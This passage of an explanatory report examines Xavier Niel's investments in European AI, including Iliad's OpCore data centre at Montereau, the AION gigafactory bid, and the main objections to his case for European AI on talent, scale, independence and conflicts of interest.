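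Very little of this was new. Mobile Europe pointed out that Iliad had revealed the OpCore plan in December 2024, when it announced its partnership with InfraVia. Lennighan wrote that the rest appeared to include Scaleway's existing supercomputer and the €100 million for Kyutai, so the €3 billion partly repeated the 2023 package. She also noted that OpCore's money was coming from the InfraVia partnership, so "Iliad invests €3 billion" overstates Iliad's own contribution.

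### Waiting to build at Montereau

OpCore's largest project is at Montereau, south-east of Paris, where the state-owned electricity company EDF closed a coal-fired power station in 2004. In November 2025 EDF announced exclusive negotiations with OpCore over a data centre of several hundred megawatts. OpCore would invest about €4 billion, and the first part would open in 2027.

By August 2026 Iliad had secured the 20-hectare site and a grid connection of up to 700 megawatts, and had a second French site for AI computing. But it said it might have to wait up to two and a half years before starting work (Musset 2026, *Data centers IA*), and complained that permits took "une éternité" (an eternity).

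Iliad's complaint about permits is hard to reconcile with its own timetable, though a company that wants faster permits has a reason to quote the longest possible wait. If the full two and a half years ran from the November 2025 announcement, building would start in mid-2028, after the first part was supposed to open. The French state had fast-tracked the project's grid connection, often the slowest part of building a data centre, and the paperwork for the building at Montereau now seems to be taking longer than the connection.

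### The AION bid

On 20 May 2026 Iliad and Scaleway joined six other companies, including EDF, Orange and the computer maker Bull, in a consortium called AION. The consortium wants to build one of the EU's planned AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training and running AI models. EDF (2026) listed Kyutai, Hugging Face and OpCore among AION's wider partners, so several organisations Niel has funded would supply the project or use it.

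Maddyness (2026) reported that AION would cost nearly €10 billion, of which Iliad was prepared to commit €4 billion. That commitment is separate from the €4 billion for Montereau. According to NEI Magazine, Scaleway's money in AION would buy chips, while OpCore would pay for a data centre to house them. Mistral wasn't a member of AION, though Scaleway's chief executive, Damien Lucas, said talks were under way.

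AION's size is less clear than its cost. Maddyness described a first phase of 100 megawatts and an eventual gigawatt, spread over several sites. The Next Web's *French companies bid $10bn for one of the EU’s five planned AI* gave 200 megawatts and computing power equal to more than 288,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Newer chips are each as powerful as several H100s, so the actual number of chips would be much lower.

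Iliad's chief executive, Thomas Reynaud, said that the consortium wanted public orders, not subsidies, and hoped for several hundred million euros' worth. For a company worried about filling an expensive data centre, an order matters more than help paying for the building because it guarantees that someone will use the centre.

The EU's offer, published on 30 July, works much as Reynaud had asked. Public bodies will buy computing time from the winners, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026) reports that the EU wants up to seven sites and cites a total of €30 billion, about €20 billion of it from private investors.

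Much less public money is certain. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) put the EU's firm commitment at around €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. France plans to contribute €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. Any further EU money depends on negotiations over the bloc's next long-term budget. AION's investors would therefore have to commit billions before knowing how much computing time governments would buy.

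Iliad would also have to find its own €4 billion. That sum plus the cost of its share of SFR equals about ten years of the group's spare cash at the current rate, so it would probably need to borrow or spread the payments over many years.

The EU has not yet chosen any winners, and EuroHPC JU, the EU body running the tender, has not named the bidders. The tender has two lots, one for up to four medium-sized sites and one for up to three larger ones. Bidding for the larger sites closed on 3 December 2026. In November, EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for the medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish approving their contributions.

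Before the extension, the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, had said to expect decisions around the start of 2027. The Commission wants the sites operating by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). If AION wins and needs a new building whose permits take as long as Iliad fears, it will miss that date. It would have a better chance of meeting it if it could put its first chips in data centres that OpCore already runs.

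## Niel's case for European AI and the objections to it

Niel has argued for European AI mostly in interviews, starting in September 2023, when he announced his first €200 million for the field. He has repeated most of the argument since, but his estimates of how much money Europe needs have varied a good deal.

### Niel's argument

Niel often begins his case for European AI with children. In September 2023 he told AFP that he didn't want "algorithms for our children that rely on our American or Chinese friends", according to Verdict. He called those friends fantastic but said that they might not have the same rules and that he didn't want all of France's data to go abroad. The Next Web (2025) quoted him making a similar point in February 2025, that American and Chinese models "are not built with the same kind of life we have in Europe".

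The worry has a practical basis, because the company that trains a chatbot influences which questions it refuses and how it describes disputed events, and the company that runs it decides what happens to users' conversations. European law can restrict some of these choices in products designed elsewhere, but a European developer could make different ones from the start.

Niel also thinks Europe has little time. *French tech mogul Xavier Niel warns that Europe will be reduced to* (Prakash, 2025) quotes a September 2024 WIRED interview in which Niel compared AI to search engines. He said that nobody could win with a new search engine now "because you were not there 25 years ago", and that if Europe missed AI too, it would be left as "the nicest place in the world for museums".

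According to PYMNTS's *Tech Investor Niel*, Niel told the Financial Times in an interview published on 17 November 2024 that Europe could already create competitive models. He said its success over the next two or three years would depend on how many projects it started and whether the best companies stayed independent. On that timeline, the result should be fairly clear by late 2027.

His optimism rests mainly on talent. The same month, he told students at École Polytechnique that every AI company and laboratory in the world had a French person in it, usually one of the school's graduates. He told the Financial Times that Europe could "create big things with a few hundred million euros". He also expected dozens or even hundreds of winners in AI, according to Mobile Europe's *Tech tycoon Niel says Europe’s AI start-ups must not ‘cash out’*.

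Niel wants founders to build those companies and keep them. He said that a business that gets an offer from a bigger company is probably worth two or three times the offer. He told Walt in 2025, "Let's stop asking our politicians to do everything", and said that creating companies was a job for "normal people". He doesn't want founders to copy America's working culture, because he thinks France's quality of life helps attract talent.

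### Talent and early sales

One problem with Niel's case is that many of the French researchers he praised work for American firms. His 2023 plan was partly an attempt to bring them home, as Advanced Television's *Niel invests €200m in AI* (2023) reported. Niel counts lower French pay as an advantage for founders, but it also gives researchers with American offers a reason to leave.

The best-known example supporting his advice on selling is DeepMind, a London start-up founded in 2010. Hogarth (2024), in *How can Europe build its first trillion dollar start-up?*, credits it with starting the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) well before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which moved control to California but also gave DeepMind access to Google's money and computers. Nobody knows how far it would have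 got without them.

Mistral fits Niel's rule of thumb. It was worth about €6 billion when he spoke to the Financial Times, less than a third of its latest valuation, so a buyer in 2024 would have got a bargain. But some of the increase is new money from investors. Mistral is also unusually successful, and founders who turn down an offer and then fail get much less attention.

Niel can also wait more easily than founders can. One of Kima's big successes can make up for many refused offers that were never repeated, but a founder usually has only one company.

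A start-up that stays independent may still leave Europe. According to a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, cited by Walt, about 30% of Europe's billion-dollar start-ups moved to the United States between 2008 and 2021.

### Scale

Kyutai has a budget of €300 million over four years, or €75 million a year. Mistral raised forty times that annual amount in its September 2026 funding round. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is more than two thousand times Kyutai's whole budget.

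The comparison with Anthropic is somewhat unfair, because those commitments cover future years and Anthropic has to run its models for a very large number of customers. Kyutai is also well funded for its size, with roughly €2.5 million a year for each of its about 30 researchers. The lab is still running three years after French Tech Journal joked, in 2023, that its money would last only a few months given the price of computing power.

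Niel has sometimes put the cost of competing much higher. In September 2023 he said that influencing the AI market took supercomputers, and that to get them "you have to invest massively". Fourteen months later he was talking about a few hundred million euros. Both statements could be true if one company buys the computers and many start-ups rent them, which is how Scaleway works. But Mistral's latest funding round and its spending on data centres suggest that a few hundred million euros pays only for the early years of a company that builds general-purpose models.

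A lab with a small budget can still lead where a good idea matters more than the amount of compute, as with Kyutai's way of generating training examples for Hibiki. It can also compete on models that have to fit on a phone and on tools with few potential customers, such as Kyutai's project for people with motor neurone disease.

These leads may not last. When Kyutai demonstrated Moshi in July 2024, Niel said that all the products on show were "the best in class worldwide", according to Fortune (2024). That was a fair description of Moshi's response speed, but not of its general knowledge. The lead in speed was also hard to protect, because any competitor can use the methods Kyutai publishes.

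The scale objection is most serious for Niel's argument about children. A child who wants help with homework needs a general assistant that can discuss any subject, and those are among the most expensive models to build. Kyutai's speech models can't do that job, so his argument depends much more on Mistral. However, a European assistant would only have to be good enough that families and teachers didn't choose an American one instead. That is a lower standard than being the best in the world, but it rises as American models improve.

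### Independence

*Billionaires including Eric Schmidt plow $300 million into a non-profit* (Berthelot and Patel, 2023) described Kyutai as part of France's push for sovereign AI. Yet one of the lab's three backers is American, and Scaleway built its AI supercomputer with chips from Nvidia, an American company.

The dependence on Nvidia's chips is more serious. No European company sells a close substitute, the American government can restrict exports, and data centres need new chips every few years. But if Nvidia stopped selling to Europe, the chips already in Scaleway's data centres would keep working, whereas a foreign cloud company could cut off a European customer the same day. European-owned data centres would therefore give Europe time to find another supplier, though they wouldn't make it self-sufficient.

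Eric Schmidt's role matters less because he gave money to Kyutai, a non-profit, so he has no shares to sell to an American company and can't take back models it has already published. But he disagrees that European rules are an advantage. At Kyutai's launch he said Europe's regulatory structure "makes no sense", starting with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Niel was on the same stage, but that doesn't mean he agreed.

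Open models make Europe more independent, but they also weaken the argument for training models in Europe. A European company can download an open model, adapt it and keep running it on its own computers whatever happens to the developer, even if the developer is American or Chinese. Relying on foreign models still has drawbacks, because further training may not remove everything the original developer built in, and a foreign company that publishes one model can keep the next one secret.

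Niel's seat on the board of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, is the hardest fact to reconcile with his case for European AI. He joined in September 2024, a year after saying he didn't want children to rely on Chinese algorithms. TikTok's algorithm chooses the videos that many European teenagers watch. According to European Newsroom, TikTok had recently withdrawn a feature that rewarded people for watching videos, after the EU began investigating risks to users' mental health.

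According to Walt, Niel is the only European on ByteDance's five-person board. He has a say in the company's strategy and might use it to make TikTok take European rules more seriously. His board seat is also consistent with his view that European innovators should be free to work with foreign partners. But a director has to look after the company's interests, and outsiders can't see what he argues for in board meetings.

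In July 2026 the French parliament voted to stop children under 15 from opening accounts on the main social networks. Niel called the law "totalement débile" (completely stupid) because teenagers would quickly find ways around it (Musset, 2026, *« Totalement débile », Xavier Niel tire à boulets rouges sur l’interdiction adoptée*). He may well be right, and plenty of people with no connection to TikTok would agree. But in 2023 he had wanted the algorithms that children use to follow European rules, and now he was attacking such a rule while sitting on the board of a company that could lose users because of it.

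### Interest

Iliad could profit from the policies Niel argues for. Digital TV Europe (2023) reported that Scaleway, Iliad's cloud subsidiary, would offer businesses a full range of AI services, along with smaller amounts of computing power for training smaller models. Niel also thinks Europe should stop relying on American cloud computing, which would take customers from Scaleway's largest competitors.

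A government could help European cloud companies by requiring public bodies to use them. Scaleway might then win contracts without cutting its prices or improving its service. AION's hope for public orders somewhat conflicts with Niel's advice to stop asking politicians to do everything, though private investors would still take most of the risk.

Niel's financial interest in European AI doesn't make his case for it wrong. People often invest in something because they believe others will need it, and he could have put the money into more American companies like Uber and Airbnb, where he has held stakes. He has also supported Kyutai, which brings Iliad little direct return because it gives its models away and anyone can run them on Amazon's computers instead of Scaleway's.

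His interest is a better reason to be cautious about claims that outsiders can't check. Iliad withholds precise figures for Scaleway and, as Lellouche reported, for Kyutai, so outsiders can't easily tell how many customers choose Scaleway because it is European, or how much more they would pay for that. A rule that made start-ups use European compute would hurt the founders Niel wants to help if it costs much more than American compute, and Scaleway would have less need of the rule if prices are about the same.

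### Risk, regulation, jobs and schools

Niel has said much more about who should build AI than about its dangers. He doesn't appear to have set out a detailed position on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

In September 2026, Le Grand Continent's interviewers, Guillaume Erner and Florent Zemmouche, introduced Niel as someone who refuses to believe Silicon Valley's prophecies. The description is theirs, not Niel's, and could refer to predictions of superintelligence, mass unemployment or human extinction. Someone could easily reject one of these predictions and worry about another.

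Kyutai's safety plans aren't evidence of Niel's views either. At the Moshi demonstration, the lab's chief science officer, Hervé Jégou, said it would use indexing and watermarking to identify audio that its AI had generated. A watermark is a hidden signal that software can detect. Publishing a model weakens this protection because people who download it can try to remove the watermark, and the lab can't recall their copies. Open models in general have this problem, and it becomes more serious as they become more capable. Niel's main public arguments for openness have been about European control and helping other developers, and they don't resolve this problem.

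Niel presents privacy and transparency as values that set European AI start-ups apart. Other business leaders give more weight to the drawbacks of regulating to protect them. Prakash cites Christian Klein, chief executive of the German software company SAP, who warned that overregulation could hold Europe's start-ups back.

Niel's harshest recent comments have been about laws that don't deal mainly with AI. On 30 October 2026 the National Assembly voted for a tax on digital data of 5.5 cents per gigabyte. In *« Ignares incompétents »*, Cadot (2026) reports that Niel called the Socialist deputies behind it "ignorant incompetents". Free sells mobile plans with large data allowances, so he had an obvious reason to care. Neither this outburst nor the one about social media shows what he thinks of the AI Act.

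On jobs, he has talked mainly about a shortage of skilled people. He told students at École Polytechnique that France needed more AI training and more researchers who stayed in the country. That doesn't settle whether AI will reduce the demand for programmers. The question is important for Niel because he has put money into both Poolside, whose models write code, and 42, the school he founded to train programmers.

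Erner and Zemmouche also say that Niel wants to put AI in schools. His concern about foreign algorithms would be stronger there, because pupils would have to use whichever assistant their school chose. Schools would also be a large new market for European models and the companies that run them, including Scaleway. Buying a European assistant could give a school more control over its pupils' data. Finding out whether pupils learned more with it would require comparing classes that used it with classes that didn't.
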